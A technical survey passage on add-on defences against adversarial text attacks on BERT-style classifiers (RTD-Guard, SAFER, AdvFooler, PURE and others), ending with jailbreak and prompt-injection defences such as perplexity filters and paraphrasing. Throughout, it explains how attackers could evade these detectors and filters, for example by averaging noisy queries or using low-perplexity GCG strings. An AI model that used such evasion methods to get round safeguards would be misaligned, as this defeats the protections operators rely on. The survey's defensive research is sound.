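reaction = logit of the original prediction − highest logit of any other label

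with both logits taken after the word's removal. A negative reaction means that removing the word changes the label.

Their example is a hostile review that begins "This is absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen" and later mentions a "sick joke". The attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", which made the classifier label the review positive.

| Version | Word removed | Negative logit | Positive logit | Reaction |
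|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | worst | 1.68 | −1.75 | 3.43 |
| Original | sick | 3.34 | −3.42 | 6.76 |
| Altered | tough | 2.14 | −1.50 | −3.64 |
| Altered | silly | 1.38 | −1.37 | −2.75 |
| Altered | absolutely | −0.31 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

The original review is still clearly negative without its strongest word, but in the altered version, removing either substitute restores the correct label. A small separate model flags altered texts based on the sorted list of reactions. Mosca and colleagues trained it on 3,000 texts, half of them altered by PWWS.

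The detector caught 94.2% of PWWS examples on IMDB and, without retraining, 97.3% of TextFooler examples. On short film reviews it caught 85.1%, but judging by the reported scores, it also flagged roughly a third of the clean reviews. In a short text, a single unaltered word may determine the label, just as an attacker's substitute does.

The main drawback is the number of queries. A 161-word review, the median length on IMDB, needs 162 runs of the classifier, including one on the full text.

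### Measuring distance from normal text

Density methods use the classifier's hidden states instead of its scores, so only an operator who runs the model can use them. Yoo and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run a sample of the training texts through the classifier and record the vector that enters the classification head, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base.
2. Compress each vector to 100 numbers that retain most of the variation.
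3. For each label, estimate the centre and spread of the vectors, leaving out outliers that would distort the estimate.
4. For a new text, find the predicted label and measure how far the text's vector z lies from that label's centre μ. Flag the text if the distance is too large.

The distance takes the spread into account. Its square is (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ), where Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary separately and together. Suppose two numbers vary independently around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The vector (3, 0) then has a squared distance of 9, but (0, 3) has a squared distance of only 1, because 3 is just one standard deviation from the second number's mean.

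This detector takes about 25 seconds to set up and needs no examples of attacks. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it detected 96.6% of TextFooler examples on IMDB but only 66.1% on SST-2, where the texts are much shorter.

The method also relies on attacks stopping as soon as the label changes, which leaves the text's vector between the two labels' normal regions. When Yoo and colleagues let TextFooler continue until BERT was at least 90% confident in the wrong label, the chance that the detector ranked a random altered review as more suspicious than a random clean one fell from 97.7% to 94.7%. An attacker with the model's weights could evade the detector altogether, though the texts were less grammatical and further from the original meaning.

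### How RTD-Guard finds suspicious words

*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, March 2026) needs neither hidden states nor examples of attacks. It uses the discriminator from ELECTRA, a publicly available relative of BERT. During ELECTRA's original training, one model replaced some words in ordinary text with plausible alternatives, and the discriminator learned to recognise the replacements. An attacker who swaps synonyms leaves similar traces, so RTD-Guard uses the discriminator to look for them without further training.

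1. The discriminator gives each token a probability of being a replacement.
2. The program masks the five tokens with the highest probabilities.
3. The classifier labels the original text and the masked one.
4. The program squares the change in confidence in the first label and flags the text if the result exceeds a threshold, by default 0.09. This corresponds to a change of 0.3.

In one example, the classifier correctly assigned a news item about an email scam to science and technology. An attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter", and the classifier chose world news with a confidence of 0.54. The program masked most of the substituted text and one word the attack had not changed. Confidence in science and technology rose to 0.96, which leaves at most 0.04 for world news. Confidence in world news therefore fell by at least 0.50, and the square of that change is at least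 0.25, well above the threshold.

Clean texts usually change less because their most out-of-place words tend to be names and rare terms, which seldom decide the label. GradMask, an earlier detector, uses gradients to find and mask the words that matter most to the prediction. In a clean review, those words often express the reviewer's opinion, so masking several of them can cause a false alarm.

The operator needs the classifier's confidence scores and two queries per text, one of which the service would make anyway. A rented classifier may not recognise the mask marker, but deleting the words instead of masking them worked almost as well in tests on AG's News.

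### RTD-Guard's results and limits

Zhu, Li and colleagues used BERT as the classifier and Yoo and colleagues' test collection, which covers three datasets (AG's News, IMDB and Yelp restaurant reviews) and four attacks (TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and TF-adj, a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on its substitutes). The table gives detection rates on AG's News at a false-alarm rate of 10%, and the time each method took to process 2,444 texts. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, here GPT-2. Simple density is an older method that does not compress the vectors or leave out outliers.

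| Detector | Access to the classifier | TextFooler (%) | PWWS (%) | BAE (%) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | none | 69.5 | 66.2 | 23.0 | 123.1 |
| Frequency-guided substitution | scores | 82.4 | 91.0 | 65.0 | 78.3 |
| Simple density | hidden states | 78.3 | 71.6 | 68.3 | 40.6 |
| Yoo and colleagues' density method | hidden states | 95.8 | 89.7 | 89.6 | 63.9 |
| Word removal | scores, many queries | 96.5 | 94.2 | 91.4 | 384.1 |
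| GradMask | gradients | 95.4 | 90.9 | 90.6 | 168.3 |
| RTD-Guard | scores, two queries | 97.5 | 98.1 | 98.1 | 35.3 |

Across three datasets and four attacks, RTD-Guard detected between 96.3% and 100% of altered texts, and it was best or equal best in 11 of the 12 combinations. Its advantage was largest against BAE. It was also the fastest detector, but adding it quadrupled the processing time from the 8.9 seconds the classifier needed alone. The standard discriminator has 335 million weights, three times as many as BERT-base. A version with 14 million weights took 28.8 seconds but detected only 90.9% of BAE examples on AG's News.

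The tests leave out SST-2, which has the shortest texts in the collection and is where the density method did worst. Masking five tokens removes almost a third of a 16-word sentence, which could easily change the label of a review that nobody has tampered with. The published figures are therefore a poor guide for a service that handles short messages.

The method also needs a discriminator trained on the language of the text, which Zhu, Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They tested only word-level attacks, and *TextShield* (2023) reports that detectors built for these attacks do worse against misspellings and worse still against rewritten sentences.

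Finally, the attacks targeted only BERT, not the detector, which examined the altered texts afterwards. An attacker who knew about RTD-Guard could download the same discriminator and choose substitutes that it did not flag. Nobody has yet measured how much this would lower the detection rate.

### Why most flags may be false alarms

The share of flagged texts that are actually altered, called precision, depends on how common attacks are as well as on the detector's accuracy, so it can be low even when the detection rate is above 90%. Suppose a service receives 100,000 texts a day, 1% of them adversarial, and its detector catches 90% of those while flagging 5% of clean texts. It will flag 900 adversarial texts and 4,950 clean ones, for a precision of about 15%.

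- It flags 900 of the 1,000 adversarial texts.
- It flags 4,950 of the 99,000 clean texts.
- Precision is 900 ÷ 5,850, or about 15%.

For any share of adversarial traffic p, detection rate d and false-alarm rate a,

precision = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)a)

The same detector gives very different results as p changes.

| Adversarial share of traffic (%) | Adversarial texts flagged | Clean texts flagged | Precision (%) |
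|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 900 | 4,950 | 15.4 |
| 10 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 66.7 |
| 50 | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7 |

When attacks are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate improves precision much more than catching the last few attacks. If 1% of inputs are adversarial, a detector that catches 90% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate has a precision of 15%. Catching every attack would raise precision to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would raise it to 65%.

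Published detection rates are usually measured with many more false alarms than a busy service can accept. At the 10% false-alarm rate used in the RTD-Guard tests, if 1% of traffic is adversarial, only 9% of the inputs flagged by a detector that catches 98% of attacks are adversarial. Mozes and colleagues also tested their method with false alarms limited to about 1% or 5%, and it detected between 33.6% and 90.0% of altered IMDB reviews, depending on the limit and the attack.

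### Why balanced tests flatter a detector

Most detector tests use about as many altered texts as clean ones, as in the last row of the table above. The detector in the example would label 92.5% of a balanced test set correctly. If only 1% of texts were altered, it would label 95% correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a detector's usefulness in service.

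Yoo and colleagues tested their detector on sets with different proportions of altered and clean texts. In one test, its F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate, was 95.0% on a balanced set but 73.7% when only about one text in ten was altered. The detection rate was 98.8% both times, so F1 fell because false alarms made up more of the flagged texts.

Balanced sets usually contain only attacks that succeeded. Real attackers also send failed attempts, which are harder to tell from clean text. When Yoo and colleagues included failed attempts, detection of BAE and TF-adj became much less reliable. Missing a failed attempt does no harm if the operator only wants correct labels, but it matters if the operator wants to keep an attacker's texts out of a survey of customer opinion.

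### Setting the threshold on the operator's own traffic

Real traffic is more varied than a test set. It may contain slang, product codes, other languages or topics absent from the classifier's training data, and a detector can mistake any of these for an attack. The false-alarm rate can vary even between samples of the same dataset. Mozes and colleagues chose a threshold that flagged at most 10% of clean SST-2 texts in one sample, but it flagged 11.4% in another.

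An operator should therefore start from the number of false alarms the service can handle. If staff can review 500 a day out of 100,000 texts, the false-alarm rate has to be about 0.5%. The operator then scores a sample of recent clean texts and sets the threshold so that 0.5% of them exceed it. The sample has to be large, because 0.5% of 1,000 texts is only 5, too few for a reliable estimate. Even with 10,000 texts, where 0.5% is 50, the count could easily vary by 14 in either direction by chance.

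The sample must also be free of attacks. If 100 of the 10,000 texts were adversarial and had the highest scores, the 50 above the threshold would all be attacks. The threshold would be too high, and the detector would miss about half of the attacks it could have caught. Before setting the threshold, someone should read the highest-scoring texts and remove any that look altered.

This procedure measures only false alarms. To measure detection, the operator has to attack some of their own texts and count how many the detector flags at the chosen threshold.

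### Rejecting, reviewing or repairing a flagged text

Rejecting flagged texts takes the least work, and it suits an operator who only needs totals. Yoo and colleagues suggest it for programs that summarise public opinion from reviews, where an attacker's text is unwanted even if the classifier labels it correctly. But the clean texts discarded by mistake may not be a fair sample. If the detector flags short or unusual reviews more often, the summary will under-represent the people who write them.

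Rejection is harder to justify when each text matters to its sender. In the 1% example, an email service would block 4,950 legitimate messages a day to stop 900 adversarial ones. An attacker who sees the rejection also learns to try a different wording.

Sending flagged texts to a person avoids most of these errors. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes a system in which the detector checks texts that have passed the classifier and a human moderator reviews any it flags. The moderator's workload depends mainly on false alarms. At 30 seconds per text, 5,850 flags a day would take about 49 hours to review. An attacker may also target the detector, so the operator should limit how many texts one sender can add to the review queue.

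The operator can also repair the text and classify it again, using either a rewriter or the changes that a detector such as frequency-guided substitution has already made. When Mozes and colleagues used frequency-guided substitution to replace the rare words in texts altered by PWWS, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 75.4% on IMDB and from 57.4% to 78.2% on SST-2. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) describes a system that flags a text when two classifiers give it very different probabilities, then generates altered copies until a statistical test selects a label.

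Repair makes false alarms less harmful, because a clean text often keeps its correct label. Replacing rare words in every clean SST-2 text lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points. The loss is probably larger among flagged clean texts, because the detector flags a text when the replacement changes the classifier's confidence. An operator should measure accuracy on those texts separately, and may want to have a person review the most consequential cases.

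### ADFAR changes only the texts it flags

In *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice*, Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021) combined detection and repair in one model, ADFAR. They gave BERT a second classification head that predicts whether a text is altered. If this head predicts that the text is clean, the system uses the ordinary label. Otherwise, the system replaces about 30% of the words, starting with rare ones, with synonyms chosen at random from a list that favours common words, then classifies the new version.

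ADFAR is not a strict plug-in. Its two heads share one BERT, and the developer trains all of it on original, altered and randomised texts, so removing the second head would not restore the original classifier. Sharing BERT also means the detector adds little computation, with a prediction taking 18.1 milliseconds on average, compared with 15.7 for plain BERT.

The table shows what each part contributed on MR, the film-review dataset, under TextFooler.

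| System | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 16.9 |
| With training on altered texts | 85.6 | 34.6 |
| With randomisation of every text as well | 85.0 | 72.8 |
| Full ADFAR, randomising only flagged texts | 86.6 | 66.0 |

Randomising only flagged texts gives 1.6 points higher accuracy on clean text than randomising every text, but 6.8 points lower accuracy under attack, because the detector misses some altered texts. By these figures, randomising only flagged texts gives better overall accuracy as long as fewer than about 19% of texts are adversarial.

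In a test on MR with equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts, ADFAR detected 84.0% of the altered texts, and 90.1% of the texts it flagged were altered. This implies a false-alarm rate of about 9%, so precision would fall to about 8% if only 1% of traffic were adversarial. That many false alarms would overwhelm human reviewers, but ADFAR handles a flagged text automatically by replacing some words and running the classifier again.

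## Adding randomness or filtering hidden states

ADFAR classifies one randomly altered version of each flagged text. Some other defences classify many random versions of every text and take a vote, while others add random noise to the model's hidden states. Filters try to remove the part of the hidden states that an attack has changed.

### Why voting can undo an attack

An attack that changes a few words often works only if those words appear together. If a program randomly deletes or replaces words in several copies of the text, many copies lose the harmful combination. The system then uses the label that most copies receive.

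Suppose the classifier labels each copy correctly with probability 0.8, independently of the others. A majority of five is right when at least three copies are right:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 = 0.942

The vote is therefore right 94.2% of the time, but inference takes five times the compute. Eleven copies would raise this to 98.8%, with eleven times the compute.

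Voting lowers accuracy if an attack pushes the probability of classifying each copy correctly below one half. At 0.4, a majority vote of five is right 31.7% of the time. Voting also helps less when the copies are not independent. Copies of one text share many words, so a single harmful word can cause most of them to be misclassified.

SmoothLLM applies the same idea to models that generate text.

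### Sample Shielding votes on fragments

*Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest* (Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022) proposes Sample Shielding, which classifies 100 random samples of a text, each containing 30% of its words, and returns the most common label. The method needs no training and works with a rented classifier, though the samples together contain 30 times as many words as the text.

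If an attack needs three altered words to appear together, a fragment that keeps 30% of the words has only a 2.7% (0.3³) chance of containing all three. But each fragment also loses 70% of the unaltered words, so the method works best on texts with many clues to the right label.

Rusert and Srinivasan assume that a website would notice hundreds of nearly identical queries. Their attacker therefore prepares the text on a private copy of the classifier and submits only the final version. The table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler in different versions of this test. The first two rows use 1,000 texts, and the last two use 100 texts and 30 fragments per vote.

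| Test | IMDB (%) | AG's News (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.0 | 18.7 |
| Attacker's copy has no defence | 74.4 | 75.5 |
| Attacker's copy has the defence, and the website draws new fragments | 80 | 81 |
| Attacker's copy has the defence, with no new draw | 18 | 48 |

The last two rows differ so much because TextFooler stops at the first vote that gives the wrong label, which often results from an unusual draw. When the website draws new fragments, the right label usually wins again. An attacker could get around this by testing each candidate text several times and keeping only one that gets the wrong label in most votes. An attacker could also resubmit the same message, since each submission gets a new draw.

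For BERT on IMDB, sampling whole sentences worked better than sampling words. It gave 78.1% accuracy in the second test and no loss on clean text, while sampling words lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 86.8%. On AG's News, sampling sentences gave only 29.6% accuracy under attack, because a short news item has too few sentences to sample from.

### What SAFER guarantees

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) makes random copies of a text by replacing words instead of dropping them. It gives each word a set of up to 100 similar words, then replaces every word in the text with a random choice from its set. The sets for "totally" and "fully" overlap heavily, so if an attacker changes "totally" to "fully", random copies of the altered text look much like random copies of the original.

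This overlap makes it possible to prove that some attacks will fail. For each word, let q be the share of its set that it has in common with the set of its least similar permitted synonym. Even if the attacker may replace every word, the share of votes for any label can change by at most

Q = 1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L

where L is the number of words. An attack could take Q from the winning label and give Q to the runner-up, so the label is safe if the winner leads by more than 2Q.

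Suppose four words in a review each have an overlap (q) of 0.95, and the rest have no permitted synonyms, so their q is 1. Q is then 1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.185. If the model labels 80% of copies "hostile" and 20% "favourable", the lead of 0.60 exceeds 2Q (0.37), so no permitted attack can change the result. With eight such words, 2Q rises to 0.67 and the guarantee no longer holds, although a successful attack may not exist.

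The program estimates the vote shares from a sample of copies, so it has to allow for sampling error. Ye and colleagues use 5,000 copies per text and accept a 1% risk of a false guarantee. For two labels, this means the lead has to exceed 2Q + 0.046. With five copies the allowance would be 1.46, more than any possible lead, so a vote that small can't certify anything, though it can still improve accuracy.

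The certificate guarantees that no combination of permitted synonyms will change the label chosen by the full vote, even if the attacker knows how the defence works. This holds only if every substitution comes from a fixed synonym table. Ye and colleagues' table lists words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The guarantee does not cover a misspelling, an added word or a synonym missing from the table.

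A certificate also shows only that the label is stable, not that it is correct, so certified accuracy counts only texts that meet both conditions. SAFER's certified accuracy was 87.35% with BERT on 1,250 IMDB reviews, but only 24.92% with a smaller network on Amazon reviews, which have five possible labels.

In tests with the smaller network on IMDB, increasing the word sets from 20 words to 100 raised certified accuracy from 65.6% to 81.2% and hardly changed clean accuracy. With 1,000 words per set, the random copies differed too much from the original, and clean accuracy fell from 88.1% to 67.5%.

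SAFER can run on an unmodified classifier, but Ye and colleagues got their BERT result after fine-tuning the top layer on randomly altered texts. That version replaces part of the deployed model, much as SHIELD does.

### How voting performs in independent tests

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, the ATINTER paper, also tested both voting methods and SHIELD, again with unlimited queries to the defended system. Each cell below gives BERT's clean accuracy, followed by 100 minus TextFooler's success rate.

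| Dataset | No defence (%) | SAFER (%) | Sample Shielding (%) | SHIELD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.4 / 4.8 | 89.3 / 8.7 | 76.8 / 6.6 | 88.8 / 6.6 |
| MR | 84.2 / 10.7 | 85.5 / 3.7 | 76.2 / 12.1 | 82.1 / 12.1 |
| MNLI | 83.5 / 1.1 | 78.0 / 1.7 | 41.4 / 17.5 | 79.5 / 2.9 |
| AG's News | 94.9 / 18.2 | 91.2 / 15.7 | 90.8 / 52.6 | 92.4 / 20.1 |

Sample Shielding cut clean accuracy on MNLI from 83.5% to 41.4%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. Whether one sentence follows from another can depend on a single word, and most fragments leave that word out. Its score of 17.5% under attack is the best in its row, but if the success rate counts only texts the system first got right, about 7% of all texts (0.414 × 0.175) keep a correct label.

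On AG's News, where many words indicate the topic, Sample Shielding helped greatly. The 52.6% is close to the 55% Rusert and Srinivasan found on the same measure when they used the vote that ended the attack. Their much higher figures therefore apply only if the attacker cannot query the live service freely.

SAFER lowered the MR result under TextFooler from 10.7% to 3.7%, so the defence made the film-review classifier easier to attack. This may be because the attacker submits many versions of each text, and a random vote could go wrong on one of them by chance.

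These results are consistent with the certificate, because TextFooler can choose words outside SAFER's synonym table, and a service that uses far fewer than 5,000 copies does not run the vote the certificate covers. The operator therefore cannot use a certified accuracy of 87% to predict accuracy under an ordinary attack.

### AdvFooler adds noise to mislead the search

AdvFooler, which Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, propose, needs only one pass through the model. Before each layer, the program adds a small random number to every entry in the hidden states:

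Zₗ = Transₗ(Zₗ₋₁ + noise)

The noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. It is small enough that the predicted label usually stays the same, but it changes the confidence scores that guide attacks such as TextFooler.

The attacker measures a word's importance by removing the word and recording how far the score for the correct label falls. Suppose removing "airlines" lowers the score by 0.30 and removing "yesterday" lowers it by 0.20. If the noise adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10 to each measurement, "yesterday" will seem more important about 24% of the time. The attacker then wastes queries on synonyms for a word that matters less. Noise disrupts the comparison of synonyms in the same way.

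The operator needs access to the hidden states but does not train anything, and chooses only the amount of noise. Hoang and colleagues increased the noise until clean accuracy had fallen by about one point. Adding noise at every layer protected the model better than adding it at one layer, and early layers mattered more than late ones.

Their tests on IMDB include SAFER, FreeLB, Textual Manifold-based Defense (TMD, a filter described below) and RanMASK, which votes over copies of the text with randomly masked words. All four protect BERT against TextFooler, and the last column gives the time to classify the whole test set.

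| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Average queries | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1 | 11.9 | 439 | 75 |
| FreeLB | 92.3 | 28.9 | 670 | 75 |
| RanMASK | 92.6 | 35.8 | 2,392 | 1,752 |
| TMD | 92.1 | 45.1 | 2,736 | 100 |
| AdvFooler | 91.9 | 49.1 | 2,759 | 77 |
| SAFER | 92.1 | 50.5 | 1,262 | 1,772 |

AdvFooler protected BERT almost as well as SAFER but added less than 3% to the running time, while SAFER made classification nearly 24 times slower. On AG's News the gain was smaller, from 36.8% to 50.1%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.14% to 93.67%. (The paper lists this drop as 0.53 points, but its own figures give 1.47.)

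Noise can also supplement adversarial training. Adding AdvFooler to a model trained with FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler attacks from 28.9% to 50.3% on IMDB and from 49.9% to 63.2% on AG's News. On IMDB, the combination was barely better than AdvFooler alone.

Wang and colleagues found much smaller benefits when they retested AdvFooler in 2025. On SST-2, it raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.32% to 11.56% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.09% to 90.55%. On MR, accuracy under attack rose from 5.35% to 14.94%, and on the paraphrase task MRPC it rose from 2.32% to 4.67%. AdvFooler also increased inference time by about half in their tests.

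Hoang and colleagues used longer texts, let the attacker alter at most 10% of the words in a film review, and capped the number of queries, while Wang and colleagues used short texts and the attacks' default settings. A query cap should favour a defence that lengthens the attacker's search, but neither group tested its effect separately. An operator with short messages should expect results closer to those of Wang and colleagues.

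A more serious problem is that an attacker can average out the noise. If the attacker in the example repeats each measurement 25 times, the standard deviation of the average falls from 0.10 to 0.02, and the chance of ranking the two words wrongly falls from 24% to about 1 in 5,000. This takes 25 times as many queries, so query limits matter more with AdvFooler than without it. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging would recover roughly the original importance scores, but did not test such an attacker.

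That test is still needed when the scores are hidden, though the noise may also hinder attackers who see only labels. Hoang and colleagues ran one label-only attack, then classified each resulting text five times and took the most common prediction. Accuracy rose from 58.3% without the defence to between 78.8% and 85.7%, depending on the amount of noise. Many of the texts had fooled the model only because of the noise in a single query.

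### PURE removes the dominant direction

PURE changes the last stage of the model, which combines BERT's output vectors, one per token, into a single vector for the text. In many language models, these token vectors share a strong common direction, and frequent words such as "the" contribute heavily to it. Wang and colleagues suggest that attackers can exploit this direction and that removing it leaves the model with fewer weaknesses.

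The module works in three steps:

1. Find the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the token vectors are largest overall. This is the first right singular vector of the table of token vectors X.
2. Subtract each token's component in that direction: X − (Xv)vᵀ.
3. Pool the results into one vector. The module first mixes the tokens with a form of attention that has no trained weights, then takes their average.

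Suppose a text has two tokens with the vectors (6, 1) and (2, −3). The squares of the first entries add up to 40 and those of the second entries to 10. The products of the two entries, 6 and −6, cancel out, so the dominant direction is (1, 0). Subtracting each vector's component in that direction leaves (0, 1) and (0, −3). If we leave out the attention step, the average is (0, −1), compared with (4, −1) without PURE.

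Now suppose an attack moves the first token to (8, 1). Without PURE, the average moves from (4, −1) to (5, −1), a distance of 1. With PURE, the dominant direction tilts slightly, and the average moves only to about (0.04, −1.17), a distance of 0.18. But if the attack moves the token to (6, 3), the average moves by 0.80 even with PURE. PURE mainly removes changes along the dominant direction, which it finds from the altered text.

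The developer has to fine-tune the whole model with PURE in place, even though the module adds no parameters. In the example, a classification head trained on averages such as (4, −1) would instead receive (0, −1), which lacks the information the head had learned to use. Wang and colleagues state that PURE is unsuitable for a model available only through an API.

PURE raised accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler from 6.32% to 30.37%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.09% to 90.88%. (Another table in the paper lists clean accuracy for the same version as 91.76%.) The largest gain was on SUBJ, a set of sentences labelled as subjective or objective, where accuracy under attack rose from 25.30% to 67.85%. Training with PURE took 1.2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, and inference took 1.1 times as long.

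Removing the dominant direction accounts for only part of the gain. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler for versions of PURE with different components. The standard version uses a randomised method to approximate the dominant direction, because this is faster than calculating it exactly.

| Version | SST-2 (%) | MRPC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.32 | 2.32 |
| Direction removal only | 10.27 | 7.83 |
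| Attention pooling only | 16.09 | 12.35 |
| Both, with an exact calculation | 24.49 | 3.86 |
| Both, with the randomised method | 30.37 | 17.22 |

On MRPC, the exact version of PURE gave almost no protection, so the method's benefit there depends heavily on randomness. Wang and colleagues suspect that unpredictable outputs make attacks harder to construct. If so, an attacker who averages repeated queries might regain some effectiveness, as with AdvFooler.

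PURE also did little for Qwen2.5, a more recent model that generates text. On SST-2, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 5.66% to 9.06% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.47% to 91.43%. Accuracy under PWWS did not change. Wang and colleagues think such models spread the effect of an attack over several directions. Removing three directions raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.18%, with clean accuracy at 91.16%. Removing five raised accuracy under TextFooler only to 13.73% and cut clean accuracy to 87.64%.

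All the models they tested had fewer than a billion weights, so it is unclear whether PURE would help larger ones.

### TMD, DiffuseDef and SHIELD

The defences in this table all change the later stages of processing, but they require different amounts of training.

| Defence | Where it attaches | What the developer trains | Accuracy under TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMD | between the text's embedding and the classifier | a network that generates embeddings | 2.3% → 44.2% on IMDB |
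| DiffuseDef | on the hidden states | a noise remover, and the model itself through adversarial training | includes the effect of adversarial training |
| SHIELD | in place of the last layer | several new classification heads | 4.8% → 6.6% on SST-2 |

*Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen and Luu, 2022) presents TMD, which modifies the embedding, a single vector that the language model produces for the whole text. TMD is based on the observation that the embeddings of ordinary texts occupy only a small part of the available space, called a manifold, and that attacks tend to push embeddings away from it. TMD replaces the text's embedding with a nearby one that an ordinary text might have produced.

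The developer trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) to learn what ordinary embeddings look like. One part generates artificial embeddings from random numbers, while another learns to tell them from real ones, which pushes the first to generate more realistic embeddings. Training needs ordinary texts but no examples of attacks.

Embeddings of ordinary texts tend to form separate clusters, which a standard generator represents poorly because its outputs form one connected region. Nguyen and Luu therefore give the generator a second input that selects a cluster, and train another network to predict this input from an embedding. In service, TMD works as follows:

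1. Compute the embedding of the incoming text and predict its cluster.
2. Generate several random embeddings from that cluster.
3. Pass the one closest to the original embedding to the classifier.

If the incoming embedding is (5, 4) and the generator produces (2, 1), (4, 3) and (6, 1), the classifier receives (4, 3), the closest of the three. The classifier may still assign the wrong label if the attack has moved the text into another cluster.

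TMD had almost no effect on clean accuracy. For BERT, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 27.9% to 50.0% on AG's News and from 10.5% to 40.9% on Yelp reviews. For RoBERTa on IMDB, it rose from 1.0% to 66.8%, and Hoang and colleagues later measured 66.4% with the defence. This agreement makes the results for long reviews more credible, but both groups used the same limits on the attacker. TMD picks its candidates at random, so some of its protection may come from inconsistent scores. An attacker could test this by averaging the scores.

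DiffuseDef has a similar aim, but it adds its noise remover to an adversarially trained model. An operator has to compare that model with and without the noise remover to tell how much of the gain comes from the noise remover itself.

SHIELD needs much less training than DiffuseDef. But in the ATINTER paper's tests, it raised results under TextFooler by less than two points on each of the four datasets and made BERT more vulnerable to some other attacks. Under TextBugger, the result fell from 31.3% to 25.1% on SST-2 and from 37.3% to 22.3% on MR.

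SHIELD also lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 to 4.0 points in these tests, whereas its developers reported almost no loss on their own datasets.

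## Add-on defences for models that generate text

A model that writes answers instead of choosing labels has no single correct output for a defence to restore. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for ways around that training. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants an answer the model should refuse to give. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but someone has hidden instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads, and the model follows them. A defence can also fail by refusing harmless requests, and one that refused everything would be useless even though it stopped every jailbreak.

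### How the threat differs from word substitution

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) point out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that nobody checks the prompts people send to a language model, so a jailbreak doesn't have to look natural. They therefore limit the attacker's computation instead of the number of altered words. In their tests, the GCG attack adds 20 tokens to a harmful request and can use up to 513,000 model evaluations.

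Making one adversarial string with GCG can take hours, even on several graphics processors, so making new ones for every training batch is impractical. Jain and colleagues tried a form of adversarial training that needs less compute, mixing harmful prompts written by people into the fine-tuning data. GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time.

Semantic smoothing is one of several proposed defences against a wider range of attacks. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) divides jailbreaks into token-level attacks such as GCG, which produce gibberish, and prompt-level attacks such as PAIR, in which a second language model drafts and revises a prompt in ordinary language. Defences that work against token-level attacks may do little against prompt-level ones.

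The tester also needs a judge to decide whether a response is harmful. The judge may be a person, a language model, a trained classifier or a simple search for a phrase that signals compliance (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023, *SmoothLLM*).

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter rejects prompts that a language model finds very unlikely. For a prompt of n tokens, it calculates

log perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

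and compares the result with a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value for any plain request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so that only the added string would trigger the filter. A second version checks the prompt in chunks of 10 tokens. Suppose 80 ordinary tokens have an average negative log probability of 3 and 20 gibberish tokens have an average of 9. The average for the whole prompt is only 4.2, but a chunk inside the gibberish scores 9.

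Both versions stopped at least 99% of GCG prompts on all five models in the test. But the first flagged an average of 6.3% of harmless instructions, and the second flagged 8.9%, ranging from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model. Jain and colleagues consider this too many to reject and suggest passing flagged prompts to another defence.

An attacker can also search for strings with low perplexity. These almost always passed the first filter, but only about 20% passed the second, and the constraint weakened the attack. Shorter strings, of 10 tokens, did better. They jailbroke the model 52% of the time and passed the second filter 32% of the time. If the two outcomes were independent, about 17% of attempts would achieve both.

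The filter needs only the prompt and a language model to score it, with no training beyond setting the threshold. *SafeAligner* (2024) scores the prompt with GPT-2, which adds little computation when the guarded model is much larger.

### Paraphrasing the prompt

Jain and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase each prompt before passing it to the guarded model. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

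| Model | Plain request (%) | With GCG string (%) | With GCG string, after paraphrasing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5 | 79 | 5 |
| Guanaco-7B | 31 | 96 | 33 |
| Alpaca-7B | 95 | 96 | 88 |

Paraphrasing usually removed the added string, but it could not make a model refuse requests that it already answered. Alpaca complied with 95% of harmful requests without any attack. Paraphrasing lowered this rate slightly because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase the request.

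Paraphrasing each request works with a rented model and needs no training, but a language model must write the paraphrase before the answer can begin. It also lowered scores for ordinary answers by about 10%, and by 15% for Guanaco. Occasionally GPT-3.5 answered the instruction instead of paraphrasing it, and Vicuna, which received that answer in place of the instruction, thanked the user for the information.

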